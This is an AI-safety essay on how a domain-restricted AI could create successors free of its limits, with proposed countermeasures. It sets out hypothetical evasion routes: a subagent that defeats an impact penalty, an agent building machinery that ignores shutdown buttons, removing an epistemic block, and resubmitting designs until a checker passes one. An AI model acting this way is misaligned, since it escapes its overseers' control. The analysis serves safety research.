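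| Channel | Missing knowledge | Dispositions | Ability to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code for an architecture or learning algorithm | Leaves no lasting gap, because the successor learns from its own data | Probably carries little, but untested | Carries it, including for subjects the designer doesn't know |
| Settings | Leave no lasting gap | Probably carry little, but untested | Carry it; one changed setting improved language prediction by 9.0% |
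| Synthetic data | Leaves a gap until other data fill it | Can carry them, most strongly between models with the same starting weights | Helps a little when human text is scarce |
| Imitated outputs | Pass the gap to a student with fresh weights, which then learns the subject roughly as a beginner would | Can carry them, even when the teacher only scores the student's text | Carry the teacher's skills, which the student may surpass |
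| Copied weights | Carry real gaps, but also any knowledge that the designer has and doesn't show | Carry all of them until further training changes them | Carry all of it |

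## Why a goal-directed system may build a successor free of its own limits

A successor can share its designer's limits because of how it was made, but a designer that pursues a goal may have a reason to leave those limits out. This is the third route to an unrestricted successor, and the only one in which the designer itself has something to gain. It requires a designer that pursues results in the world and doesn't merely answer questions.

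Suppose a chemistry AI is trained to predict protein shapes by giving whichever answer best matches the measured shape. Building a successor wouldn't help it do this unless the best answer happened to be a system that learns. Now suppose a second AI's goal is to have as many proteins as possible correctly predicted by the end of the year. More computers would help it reach that goal, and so would a better program than itself. If its ignorance of people slows the work, perhaps because it can't understand the laboratory's notes, a successor that can understand them would help too.

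### Whether a scientific AI would have goals

Some alignment researchers expect any AI capable of very ambitious science to be goal-directed. Someone who asks for a cure for cancer can describe only the outcome, such as a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient unharmed, because nobody knows the steps. Over years of work, the AI would meet obstacles that its training never covered. It couldn't store a response to each one in advance, so it would have to work out which actions still lead to the outcome. An AI that does this reliably is in effect pursuing the outcome, however it works internally.

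On this view, limits on an AI's conduct are weaker than they look, because a system that can find ways around obstacles to its goal can also find ways around those limits. An AI barred from making false statements, for example, could still mislead people by choosing which true ones to tell them. Similarly, an AI restricted to certain domains might get around that restriction by building a successor without it.

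Critics compare research to chess. A chess program searches for strong moves but doesn't try to stop anyone from switching it off, because its search considers nothing outside the game. A research AI could likewise select ideas for their scientific merit without considering what happens once someone reads them, though its trainers would have to take care to reward the ideas' merit and not their effects. Defenders of the first view think it is very hard to keep a capable scientific AI's search this narrow, because even an AI whose only aim is to finish a calculation has a reason to acquire more computers.

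Recent events partly support the critics. AI has now proved the Riemann hypothesis, and as far as critics can tell, the systems involved made no attempt to gain power. But mathematics is the part of science most like chess, because a proof is right or wrong whatever anyone does with it. Curing cancer, by contrast, takes experiments, equipment and months of revising plans. Hubinger's STEM AI, which works on abstract problems in a sandbox, is closer to the chess program than to a system that could do this. The third route is therefore least likely for the systems that best fit the original proposals, and becomes more likely once operators give such a system a long project and the means to carry it out.

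### Agents that settle for enough

A system with goals might be safe if its goals were modest. A *maximiser* chooses whatever gives it the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how well an outcome meets its goal and expected utility is the probability-weighted average over possible outcomes. A *satisficer* accepts anything whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. If each paperclip has a utility of one and the threshold is 9, a satisficer could stop once it was 90% sure it had made ten.

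Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that a satisficer might not remain one. A maximiser with the same utility function does at least as well in expectation, unless others punish it for being a maximiser. So if a satisficer has a plan that reaches its threshold, it can also reach the threshold by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the planning to the maximiser. For a system that can easily rewrite itself, this may be the simplest option.

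A commenter supplied a case in which it is the only thing that works. A satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it 9, and if it turns those down, it gets 10. The satisficer knows that it would accept the 9, because 9 is enough. Its expected winnings before the toss are therefore

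½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

which is below its threshold. A maximiser would turn down the 9, so its expected winnings are

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

The satisficer can reach its threshold only by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

An AI without a self-model could hardly plan to rewrite itself in this way. But other commenters pointed out that a satisficer unable to change its own code could build a separate maximiser. Building a system that gathers as much as it can is often a simple way to get enough, and that system may keep gathering after its maker has enough.

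The definition also drew objections. Suppose the agent counts every paperclip after the ninth as worthless, instead of aiming for an expected nine. Both strategies in the game are then worth 8.5 to it, and it has no reason to change. Armstrong answered that this agent is already a maximiser, but of a capped quantity. It might count its nine paperclips over and over to become slightly more certain that it has them. He thought the remaining disagreement was about words.

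By 2015 Armstrong had come to think the real problem was that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined. Suppose an agent can reach its threshold by pressing a button within the next minute. It could just press the button, or it could first send out a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese. Both plans reach the threshold, and nothing in the agent's goal favours the first. For a satisficer to do only the minimum, as people imagine it would, its designers would have to define the minimum and build it in. This claim is weaker than the 2011 claim but harder to escape. A restricted designer of this kind could build an unrestricted successor without any reason to prefer one, because nothing in its goal counts against doing so.

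Armstrong's *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) also describes an agent that tries to keep its expected utility within a range, so that too much is as bad as too little. In his example, three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, and the range is 4 to 6. One action is removed at random, and the agent chooses between the other two. A maximiser would get 5, 10 or 10, depending on which action was removed. That averages 8.33, which is above the range, so the agent has a reason not to become a maximiser. One policy that suits it is to choose 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, which averages 5. These preferences are circular, so no maximiser could have them.

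However, the design permits a random mixture of an extreme plan and a bad one. A minimiser in the same example would average 1.67. If the agent tossed a coin to decide whether to build a maximiser or a minimiser, its expected utility would be (8.33 + 1.67) / 2 = 5, in the middle of its range, and half the time it would build the maximiser that its designers wanted to rule out. Armstrong added that the design is highly unstable and would usually change itself into something else very quickly.

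### A penalty that a subagent escapes

Some researchers have tried to limit an agent's side effects or power with an *impact penalty*, which lowers the agent's score when it changes too much. Armstrong showed how a subagent can defeat one such penalty in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). His example uses a gridworld, a grid of squares where a robot can move one square per turn.

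The robot, A, gets a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. A's ability to press a red button serves as a measure of its power. This ability increases as A gets closer to the red button, and A receives a penalty when the ability changes. Armstrong doesn't specify how much a reward shrinks with each turn of delay. If a reward keeps nine tenths of its value each turn, and A starts eight turns from the red button, A's ability to press it is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.

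The penalty also needs a *baseline*, a state of the world to compare with the actual one. The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state that would have followed if A had done nothing on its latest turn. Next to A are the parts of a second robot, which A can use as follows:

1. A assembles the subagent without its legs. A is still eight turns from the red button, so its ability is still 0.43 and it pays no penalty.
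2. A programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns and after that to do whatever A would like. Walking is still A's best way to the red button, so the penalty is still zero.
3. A attaches the legs and switches the subagent on. If A now set off for the red button, the two idle turns would keep the subagent out of its way. A's ability is again unchanged.
4. From then on, A does nothing. The penalty compares what A did with doing nothing, and these are now the same, so it is zero on every turn, whatever the subagent does.

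Nobody has given the subagent a penalty of its own, so it can pursue the reward without restraint.

Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who works on impact penalties, replied in the discussion of *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* (2020), another of Armstrong's essays, that this version of the penalty misses every delayed effect, with or without a subagent. An agent that lit a long fuse and then stood still would also escape it. The intended remedy is an *inaction rollout*, which follows both versions of the world for many more turns in which A does nothing. The subagent's later actions then count against A if they cause any outcome that the penalty tracks. Designers can choose these outcomes so that a subagent is bound to cause at least one, for example by tracking whether the world reaches any state other than the one that existed before A built the subagent.

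Armstrong answered that rollouts in effect replace the stepwise baseline with a fixed one, the *inaction baseline*, in which A does nothing from the start (here, the moment when A creates the subagent). A fixed baseline restores part of the penalty. To see which part, suppose that A is penalized only for becoming better able to press the red button than it was at first. A short corridor to the blue button runs past the red one, and a long corridor avoids it. The table assumes that A needs five turns to build the subagent.

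| Plan | Turns to the blue button | Reward | Highest penalty on any turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takes the short corridor | 9 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| A takes the long corridor | 28 | 0.05 | 0 |
| A builds a subagent, which takes the short corridor | 14 | 0.23 | 0 |

If the penalty has a large weight, A's best choice is to build a subagent. The penalty measures only A, which is still eight steps from the red button when the subagent is one step away. Building the subagent is worthwhile as long as it takes fewer than 19 turns.

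The penalty still limits the subagent in some ways. If the subagent had to cross the red button to reach the blue one, A could get the red button pressed just by waiting. A's measured ability would then rise, and the penalty would return. In this case, a penalty on being able to press the red button works as a penalty on pressing it. The penalty would also return if A could order the subagent to press the red button, since an obedient subagent adds to A's power. A therefore does best to build a subagent it doesn't fully control, although its designers would want the opposite.

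Krakovna's reply holds for effects, because with rollouts A cannot use a subagent to hide changes in the things that the penalty tracks. But rollouts do not restore the limit on gaining power, which was a main purpose of this kind of penalty. A limit on losing power works better. If A had to give the subagent its own legs, A could no longer reach the red button and would be penalized for that, unless the subagent still obeyed A.

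Designers might try to measure the subagent's power as well, but they would first have to define a subagent. Armstrong compares it to a boulder that A has set rolling past the red button. Momentum keeps the boulder from turning towards the button, and a program does the same for the subagent, so it is hard to explain why only the subagent "could" have pressed it. He suspected that this problem has no solution. Krakovna didn't think her remedy needed one, because the penalty requires only recognising the state before the subagent existed. Designers also have to set the penalty low enough for the agent to do something useful, and Armstrong still worried that building a well-programmed subagent might incur a smaller penalty than any safe and useful action.

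### Rules about a system and rules about the world

The penalty on A's power is an indexical restriction, because it concerns what one particular robot could do. *Twenty billion questions*, an impact measure Armstrong proposed earlier, is not indexical. It measures how far a very large number of facts about the world differ from what they would have been if the agent had never acted. With that baseline, a subagent makes no difference, because a changed fact counts whichever robot changed it.

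But the baseline matters as much as the facts being measured. With the stepwise baseline, a subagent defeats even the twenty billion questions measure, because A can make the comparison empty by doing nothing while the subagent acts. The inaction baseline also refers to A, but only to set a reference point that A's later actions cannot change. A restriction that measures facts about the world can therefore still stop applying outside a system if the system can affect what those facts are compared with.

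The rule "This system must not model humans" is indexical, meaning that it restricts only the system it is given to. An AI that forecasts electricity demand could follow this rule and still rely on a separate learner that models people. Suppose its own forecasts are wrong by 6% on average and the learner's by only 4%, because the learner has learned when people cook, sleep and go on holiday. If the AI pursues accurate forecasts as a goal, it has a good reason to build the learner. It only has to detect that the learner's forecasts are better, which doesn't require knowing that people exist or that its own knowledge has a gap.

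A rule about the world, such as "no system that contributes to these forecasts may model humans", would also cover the learner. If that rule were part of the AI's goal, building the learner would count as a failure. But the AI would have to recognise when it had made a model of humans, which requires some of the knowledge its builders withheld.

### What an agent preserves in its successor

An agent usually passes its goals on to its successor. An agent that pursues paperclips evaluates a possible successor by the number of paperclips it would make. A successor that pursued staples would make very few, so the agent has a reason not to build it. The LessWrong wiki's entry *tiling agents* describes agents that create similar or slightly better versions of themselves, which do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The theory of tiling concerns when the first agent can trust the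 later ones to keep its goals.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this in 2013 for agents that act only on what they can prove. The obstacle they found was Löb's theorem, a result in logic which implies that a consistent proof system of the usual kind cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Such an agent therefore has trouble approving a successor that reasons by the same rules, even if that successor will also act only on proofs.

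This *Löbian obstacle* doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketched some first results for these. In the simplest one, an agent picks a single policy that covers every situation it might face, and it picks the policy with the highest expected utility. The proof that it has no reason to modify itself goes as follows:

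1. Assume that the agent's success depends only on its outward behaviour, not on how it thinks.
2. Take any policy that includes modifying itself. Some other policy produces the same outward behaviour with no modification.
3. By the assumption in step 1, the two policies have the same expected utility. So the agent never strictly prefers the one that modifies it.

Demski and colleagues found this result unsatisfying because the agent plans everything in one calculation, whereas a realistic agent has to trust later decisions that it can't predict. They also proved a version for an agent that decides one situation at a time, but they had to assume that its decisions never work against one another.

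Even the simple proof does not apply to a domain-restricted system, because step 2 requires that the agent could itself produce any behaviour that a modified version would produce. A system with no knowledge of people cannot predict how an auditor will react, but a successor might, and could then achieve results that no policy of the original system could. Building that successor would therefore serve the original's goal. Step 1 doesn't protect the restriction either, because if success doesn't depend on how a system thinks, a limit on what it thinks about has no value to the system in itself. Demski and colleagues caution that a desirable property generally does not tile in isolation, and that a tiling argument must cover enough of the rest of the agent.

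Safety researchers had already met this problem in work on off switches. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI *corrigible* if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. They looked for a utility function that makes an agent shut down when someone presses a button and gives it no reason to prevent or cause the press. They also wanted the agent to have a reason to build other agents only if those agents obey shutdown commands too. Apart from these requirements, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

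One candidate, *utility indifference*, corrects the agent's utility so that it expects to do equally well whether or not anyone presses the button. Let N be its utility from normal operation and S its utility from shutting down properly. If someone presses the button, the agent receives S + f, where

f = E[N if nobody presses] − E[S if someone presses]

Soares and colleagues proved that this agent does shut down when someone presses the button. They then imagined it writing software to control the heavy machinery on a building site. With invented numbers, its choice might look like this:

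| Software | N | S | f | S + f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the machines when someone presses the button | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Ignores the button | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent prefers the software that ignores the button, whether or not it expects anyone to press it. The correction f compensates for the full loss of 1,000, so the agent would accept that loss to save one unit of effort. Soares and colleagues proved that this holds however small the saving and however large the loss. When someone presses the button, the agent stops but its machines keep working.

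Soares and colleagues thought it generally unsatisfactory to add a penalty for building agents without off switches, because an agent with a reason to avoid its limits would look for something the penalty didn't cover. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. It would be better to build an agent that never has a reason to avoid its limits.

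Requiring the agent to put passing on its shutdown behaviour above everything else would not work either, since it might use enormous resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down. Designers therefore have to decide how much of its normal goal an agent should give up to preserve a restriction in the systems it builds. Soares and colleagues left that question open, and none of the utility functions they examined met all their requirements.

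## Ways to make a restriction apply to whatever the system builds

Soares and colleagues describe an agent that obeys its own off switch but builds machines that don't obey theirs. To keep a domain restriction from failing the same way, builders could try changing the designing system's goals, what it may hand over, what it knows, or who can use its designs.

### Passing on a purpose, or having no descendants

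*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) defines terms for this problem in its chapter on one stakeholder instructing many AI systems. If system A takes actions that create system B, then B and all of B's descendants are *descendants* of A. A has a *heritable purpose* to the extent that its own actions and its descendants' collective actions benefit the same objective. For example, a company has a heritable purpose if it only ever creates subsidiaries that serve its original mission.

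A system A can create another system B intentionally, subserviently or accidentally. It does so intentionally when its own planning favours actions that produce B, and subserviently when a person or another AI uses it as a tool for making B. An accidental case would be a STEM AI that is asked for a protein predictor and returns a general learner. A harmless program that trains other AI systems would lack human survival as a heritable purpose if someone could use it to train a dangerous one. Critch and Krueger add that human civilisation would also lack it as a heritable purpose if an AI that people had built caused human extinction.

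Critch and Krueger described two approaches. Researchers could define "creating a descendant" precisely enough to build AI systems that never do it. Or they could build systems that pass on a purpose, such as protecting humanity, unless they find this too difficult or risky. Critch and Krueger expected the second approach to be harder because it also needs a definition of a heritable purpose. Neither term had a good definition. Some candidate definitions were too restrictive to apply to real systems, and others were too permissive to guarantee safety even in theory.

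A heritable purpose is a poor fit for a domain-restricted system. A system that doesn't know what people are cannot aim to protect them, so its purpose would have to be something like predicting protein shapes. A successor with detailed models of humans might serve that purpose very well. The original system's builders want the successor to have the same gap in its knowledge, but a gap in knowledge is not a purpose it can pass on. Critch and Krueger also worried that methods for making one purpose heritable could make other purposes spread from one system to the next.

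A rule against building other AI systems looks more promising, because the designer only has to recognise when it is making one and doesn't need to know about people. But some ordinary requests make it hard to judge whether the result would be an AI system.

Suppose operators ask for a program that compresses earthquake records. A good compressor predicts the next symbol and gives likelier symbols shorter codes, using about log₂(1/p) bits for a symbol with probability p. Many compressors improve their predictions as they read, which is a form of learning. Given human text instead, a powerful compressor that learns this way would learn to predict what people write, and someone could then generate text by choosing continuations that it encodes in few bits. The file-compression software on a home computer does a weak version of the same thing, but hardly anyone would call it an AI system.

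An optimiser such as Lion is clearly not an AI system, since it does nothing until someone uses it to train a network. It is less clear whether the search that found Lion "created" the models that people later trained with it. One test is whether those models would have been worse without Lion. By that test, the search created some of the models but not others, because Lion helped with only some tasks, and nobody could have known which models these would be when the search ran.

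A faster way to multiply matrices is not itself an AI, but it could speed up almost every neural network, along with weather forecasts and engineering simulations. A ban on creating descendants that covered such methods would also ban a good deal of pure mathematics, while one that excluded them would let a restricted designer accelerate AI development as a whole.

Critch and Krueger doubted that people could simply judge each case as it comes when systems can copy themselves, or build new systems, in ways that people wouldn't easily recognise. Standard theory offers little help because it usually assumes a sharp boundary between an AI and its surroundings, with fixed channels for input and output, whereas real systems are part of the physical world and can affect it in other ways. Critch and Krueger suggested starting with experiments in simple simulated worlds, where descendants are easy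 to identify, and learning to predict which behaviours produce them.

### Recognising an unknown subject

Builders could instead let the designer AI make systems that learn, and try only to keep models of humans out of them. The AI would then have to recognise models of humans without knowing what people are.

An AI might inspect a learner that forecasts electricity demand and find an internal signal that rises at about seven each morning, falls towards midnight, and shifts by an hour on two dates a year. A person would guess that the signal tracks people getting up and going to bed, and that the shifts are clock changes. An AI that had never heard of people would see only a cycle like the tides. Its builders could describe models of humans to it in more detail, but a description good enough to identify all such models would teach it a great deal about people.

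Yudkowsky used *epistemic exclusion* to mean a limit that stops an AI from modelling some part of reality, or lets it do so only with models too crude to give the best possible predictions. He wanted the exclusion to be *reflectively stable*, meaning that the AI would not want to model the excluded subject either. Such an AI would have no reason to remove the exclusion from itself or, if it also cared what its successors modelled, to leave it out of them. Reflective stability addresses the AI's motives, but the AI would still have to recognise the subject it wanted to avoid.

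Builders could partly avoid this problem by applying the same restriction to every model, whatever its subject, such as a limit of 50 adjustable numbers. The designer could count the numbers without knowing what any of them represents. Models this crude could not represent much psychology, but unfortunately they could not represent much biochemistry either.

An AI might also remove an exclusion that it noticed. The essay *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* imagines an AI whose makers have blocked it from thinking about distant superintelligences. The AI finds the block and realizes that its makers probably meant to protect it. But a hostile superintelligence could have planted the same block to hide its own influence, so the AI removes the block to be sure. The essay acknowledges that this is only one scenario and has obvious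 objections. One is that the AI had a clue from reading a novel about a similar deception. An AI that merely lacked knowledge of people would have no block to find. But an AI that has to keep such knowledge out of its successors needs a rule to check its designs against, and it could notice and question that rule.

An outside checker could do the recognising instead. People, or an AI that knows about people, would inspect each successor and tell the designer only whether it had passed, so the designer could remain almost as ignorant as before.

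But if the checker inspected an untrained learner, the protein program would pass, because the learner would not yet contain any facts about people. A trained successor is easier to test, but the result applies only to its current weights, and the same learner could acquire a human model from other data. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers discover what an AI system can do after training it, rather than defining this beforehand. The checker would therefore have to test the system again whenever anyone with a copy of the design retrained it. Checking the data first would not remove this need, since researchers have shown that screening generated training data can fail.

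The designer could also wear the checker down without meaning to. Suppose the checker wrongly passes one in 200 of the successors that contain human models, and its mistakes are independent. If the designer submits 200 such successors, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (199/200)²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A designer that revises its work until it passes is searching for whatever the checker misses, even if it doesn't know what the checker tests for. Each pass-or-fail verdict also gives the designer up to one bit of information about what the checker tests for.

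Self-improving robots raise a similar problem, for which Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, recommend an independent evaluator with tasks and scoring rules that the improving system cannot read, train on or change. They consider this essential when a system revises its own verification procedure, because a procedure that judged its own revisions could come to accept more updates without getting any better. Once the results of even these protected tests have influenced later designs, the tests no longer provide independent evidence, so the evaluator needs new tests or a statistical correction.

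Human checkers would be slow, but a designer that knows nothing about them could not deliberately appeal to their tastes, according to the argument about audits in *Thoughts on Human Models*. An AI checker would be faster, but its builders would first have to make a capable AI that understands people, which domain restriction was meant to avoid. Such a checker would be less dangerous than an unrestricted AI scientist if it could only answer "pass" or "fail".

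### A refusal that each generation passes on

A system could also refuse to help build any successor that lacked its restriction. Patell and Guest (2026) raise this idea in *Demonstrating Restraint*, where they consider how the United States could reassure rival countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One possibility is a guarantee that American AI systems cannot or will not help with such an attack. But AI systems already help to develop later ones, so a system that kept the guarantee might still help to build one without it. Patell and Guest suggest that system n could refuse to help create system n + 1 unless system n + 1 will include a guarantee.

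The reasoning resembles a proof by induction. If the first system has the guarantee, and every system that has it helps to build only systems that also have it, then all later systems in the series have it. This requires the guarantee to refer to itself. If the guarantee were only "never help with an attack", the first system could build a second that never helps with an attack, but the second could build a third that does. A lasting guarantee would have to be "never help with an attack, and never help to build a system without this guarantee". A rule against human models would need a similar clause.

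Patell and Guest expected this to be extremely difficult. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and a refusal that persists through many generations would presumably be harder still. Even small failure rates add up. Zhou and colleagues give a general limit for robots that change over several rounds, which also applies to generations of AI. If the chance of failure in generation k is at most δₖ, then

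P(at least one failure in K generations) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_K

If each generation has a 2% chance of losing the guarantee, the chance of losing it within 20 generations is at most 40%. If the failures are independent, the chance is about 33%. The 40% limit holds even if they are not independent, but each δₖ has to be correct for the system in generation k. A failure rate that developers measured on the third system may be badly wrong for the twelfth. A single failure also matters more here than in a series of separate tests, because nothing requires later systems to restore the guarantee.

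Patell and Guest also worried about what would happen if the method worked. Developers may need to change an AI's goals to correct dangerous mistakes, and this method is designed to make such changes harder. Someone could also use it to lock in badly chosen or malicious principles. Suppose builders forbid any model of human behaviour and later find that a medical AI needs to predict whether patients will take their pills. Every system in the series would refuse to help build that predictive model. The builders could still build it themselves, unless they had come to depend on their AI systems for such work.

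A restricted designer would also often fail to notice when to refuse, because it knows too little about people and the AI industry to guess how others would use a compressor or a faster matrix multiplication algorithm. Refusal across generations therefore works better for systems that are not domain-restricted. With either kind of system, it does nothing about a rival's system that never had the guarantee.

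### Outputs that people can check

Another approach is to let the designing system hand over only things that people know how to check, instead of trying to predict what a successor might become. A result from the theory of computation helps explain why this might be necessary.

*Rice's theorem*, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns what programs do, as opposed to how someone has written them. If some programs have a certain property of this kind and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it. One such property is that a program, when given a certain collection of human text, produces a good predictor of what people will say. The proof for this case goes as follows:

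1. Suppose that a checker can decide this for every program.
2. Take a learner G that is known to produce a good predictor from the text, and any other program P. Write a new program that first runs P, ignores the result, and then trains G on the text.
3. If P eventually stops, the new program goes on to produce the predictor. If P runs for ever, the new program never reaches the training step and produces nothing.
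4. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether P ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

The theorem rules out only a checker that is right about every possible program, with no limit on how long the program runs. With a time limit, a checker can train the learner for that long and test the result, but it would have to repeat this for every other combination of dataset and amount of computing that someone might use. The theorem also allows a checker that is right about many programs and answers "don't know" about the rest.

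Yudkowsky (2015), in *Nonperson predicate*, described a one-sided test of this sort for preventing an AI from accidentally simulating a conscious person. The test answers either "don't know" or "definitely not a person". It may answer "don't know" about many harmless computations, but it must never clear a computation that is a person. Its designers therefore don't need a full theory of consciousness, only certainty about some things that lack it. A test that cleared only rocks would be safe, but nobody could build a capable AI from the computations it allowed.

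Operators can also use a whitelist, approving a few kinds of output that they understand and refusing everything else, including much that would have been harmless. Arbital describes a related idea called a *conservative concept boundary*. Given some examples of burritos, an AI draws a fairly simple boundary around them that includes as little else as possible, which makes the next thing it produces more likely to be a burrito. For a drug-design AI, the boundary might allow only lists of up to 200 atoms and their positions, in a fixed format. Such a list cannot learn, so the operators don't have to work out what it might learn from web text.

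Some outputs are much easier to check than others:

| Output | What a check can establish | What could still reach a successor |
|---|---|---|
| A small molecule | It is stable and, after laboratory tests, has the intended effect | Almost nothing |
| A verdict on whether a chosen statement has a valid proof | The statement is true, if the proof is valid | Up to one bit per question |
| A complete proof | Every step follows from the ones before | Any method that the proof contains |
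| A large table of predictions | The predictions match measurements held back for testing | Training data that pass on some of the designer's skill |
| A program | It works on the cases tested, or meets a specification if it comes with a proof | A general learner |

Even a molecule needs a size limit, because it could contain a program. DNA can store up to two bits per letter, so a strand of 100,000 letters could hold 25 kilobytes, which is more than the code for a simple language-model trainer takes up. The program would matter only if someone knew it was there, and an AI without a goal would have no reason to hide one.

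Proofs are attractive because a short, simple program can check every step, so operators don't need to trust the AI or know how it found the proof. But a correct proof can still contain a useful method. A proof that computers can solve a problem quickly often gives a fast method for solving it, and that method might also speed up the training of neural networks. Operators could avoid this by choosing a statement themselves, letting a program check the AI's proof, and destroying the proof unread. They would then learn only whether the AI had proved the statement. This helps when they already know what to ask, but much of mathematical research is finding the right statement. If they let the AI suggest statements, it could again pass on ideas of its own.

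The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has supported a more ambitious scheme. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI control something important, such as an electricity grid, only within limits that people had agreed on. It would work roughly as follows:

1. AI systems help experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, along with a specification of what counts as safe, such as a maximum probability that someone is injured. Teams of people audit the model.
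2. AI systems train a controller for the task and search for a proof that it meets the specification.
3. The proof comes with a certificate that a simple program can check. The program is simple enough for people to verify by hand.
4. If the check fails for the best-performing controller, a more cautious one takes over.

This avoids the problem that Rice's theorem raises, because the AI has to find a program it can prove safe and supply the proof, so the checker doesn't have to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. The specification can also describe what happens in the world, not just what the AI does, so in principle it could cover harm that the controller causes through a subagent.

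The guarantee is only as reliable as the model of the world behind it. For early demonstrations, Dalrymple looked for problems that scientists already understand in principle and that are difficult mainly because they have many parts, such as supply chains, clinical trials and electricity grids. Nobody has a comparable model of everyone who might obtain a learning program and everything they might train it on. Even a correct proof that a program predicts protein shapes to a certain accuracy could leave unknown how well the program would learn from conversations.

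The gatekeeper also builds on leading AI models, which know a great deal about people, so its safety comes from the checks rather than from ignorance of people. ARIA (2025) explained in November that it had dropped plans for a dedicated machine-learning team because it expected AI progress to soon provide many of the abilities the scheme needs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes an open-source toolkit that would let large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified work quickly. If the toolkit succeeds, operators could add more kinds of output to a whitelist, perhaps including controllers with fixed weights. Programs that keep learning would still be much harder to approve.

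### Removing machine learning from the designer

An AI designer that knew nothing about machine learning might be unable to design any learning system. Its builders could filter the subject out of its training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did with part of biology. But machine learning has no clear boundary with the rest of science, which makes it hard to filter out.

Suppose a chemist believes that the speed of a reaction, y, is proportional to the concentration of an ingredient, x, so that y = wx for some unknown number w. The chemist can begin with a guess and improve it after each measurement:

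new w = w + r × x × (y − wx)

The small positive number r sets the size of each correction. When x is positive, the rule raises w if the prediction wx is too low and lowers it if the prediction is too high. This is curve fitting, which scientists do every day, and it is also how an artificial neuron with one input and one weight can learn. A modern neural network consists of millions of neurons connected in layers and trained by backpropagation. Filtering out the chemist's rule would also remove much of statistics, but keeping it would leave the designer with the basic idea of machine learning.

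The scientific losses would be large even with a careful filter. Researchers use machine learning to predict protein structures, pick out rare events in particle collisions and search telescope images. A designer that could not build such tools would have to do without them or ask its operators for finished ones. Some of the mathematics of neural networks comes from the physics of magnets, so a strict filter would also remove some physics unrelated to AI.

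The designer might also rediscover what the filter removed. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* kept narrow biological facts out of the models, and nobody can deduce such facts by reasoning alone. But much of machine learning follows from mathematics. A simple search by Real and colleagues rediscovered a basic neural network with some help, so a capable scientific AI that can use calculus could probably do the same.

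Facts about what works in very large networks are harder to deduce. Small tests can mislead, as Chen and colleagues found, so learning these facts takes many expensive experiments. Builders could withhold the results of those experiments and the computers needed to repeat them. This would probably delay a designer more than removing textbooks would, and it would do less harm to science. But the operators could undo the delay by running the experiments themselves and sending the designer the scores.

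### Limits on people and computers

A restriction could instead apply to whoever might train the successor. In the protein example, the engineer needed a learning program, a large collection of human text and enough computing power. A laboratory could require a second person's approval before anyone retrained a program that the STEM AI had written. This would take little effort, and the STEM AI would not have to recognise anything. But the rule would work only if it bound everyone with a copy of the program.

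Text and programs are easy to copy, but large collections of AI chips are expensive and hard to hide. A government could therefore require permission for large training runs, no matter who or what designed the system. Proposed treaties on AI research would apply similar limits across borders. Patell and Guest think proving to another country that no secret, highly capable AI exists might require tracking large amounts of computing power, so that nobody could train one in a hidden data centre. Inspections for this purpose could be intrusive, and companies and governments have secrets to protect.

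Engineers have also proposed chips with built-in mechanisms that could enforce limits on what people train. Such chips might take several years to develop, according to work that Patell and Guest cite. Even then, they point out, an AI without any obviously threatening abilities could still contribute to research that produces threatening technology.

A restricted designer that does its job well could undermine limits on computing by making training more efficient. Suppose that a law requires permission for any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, because existing methods need at least that many to produce a dangerous system. If the designer finds a method that needs only a fifth as many, the same system takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations and no longer requires permission. Lion achieved a saving of this size on one large image collection. Regulators could lower the threshold, but they would first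 have to learn that the new method existed, and they would then have to examine many more ordinary projects. A law could require laboratories to report large gains in efficiency before sharing the methods behind them, but it would work only if people measured those gains and reported them honestly.

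## What successor design leaves of domain restriction as a safety strategy

When supporters call domain restriction safe, they may mean that a restricted system is less dangerous than an ordinary AI of similar ability, or that building one makes the world safer. Successor design mostly threatens the second claim. In the protein example, the STEM AI never deceives anyone and its audits are as trustworthy as its builders hoped, but danger comes from a program that somebody else trains months later.

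Invented numbers show how the two claims can come apart. Suppose a laboratory can build either an ordinary scientific AI with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe or a STEM AI with a 1% chance. Other developers' systems add a separate risk of 10%, which rises to 16% if the laboratory's AI finds much better training methods and they spread. If the risks are independent, the total chance of a catastrophe is:

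| | Laboratory builds an ordinary AI | Laboratory builds a STEM AI |
|---|---|---|
| No new training methods spread | 14.5% | 10.9% |
| New training methods spread | 20.2% | 16.8% |

The STEM AI is the better choice in both rows, and would be the worse choice only if its methods spread and the ordinary AI's did not, which makes the comparison 16.8% against 14.5%. This could happen if people were less careful with the STEM AI's outputs because its overseers had confirmed that it never thought about people. The claim about the world therefore depends on whether anyone runs the designs on unrestricted data and whether the results add to dangers that would exist anyway.

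### Help with building AI but not with aligning it

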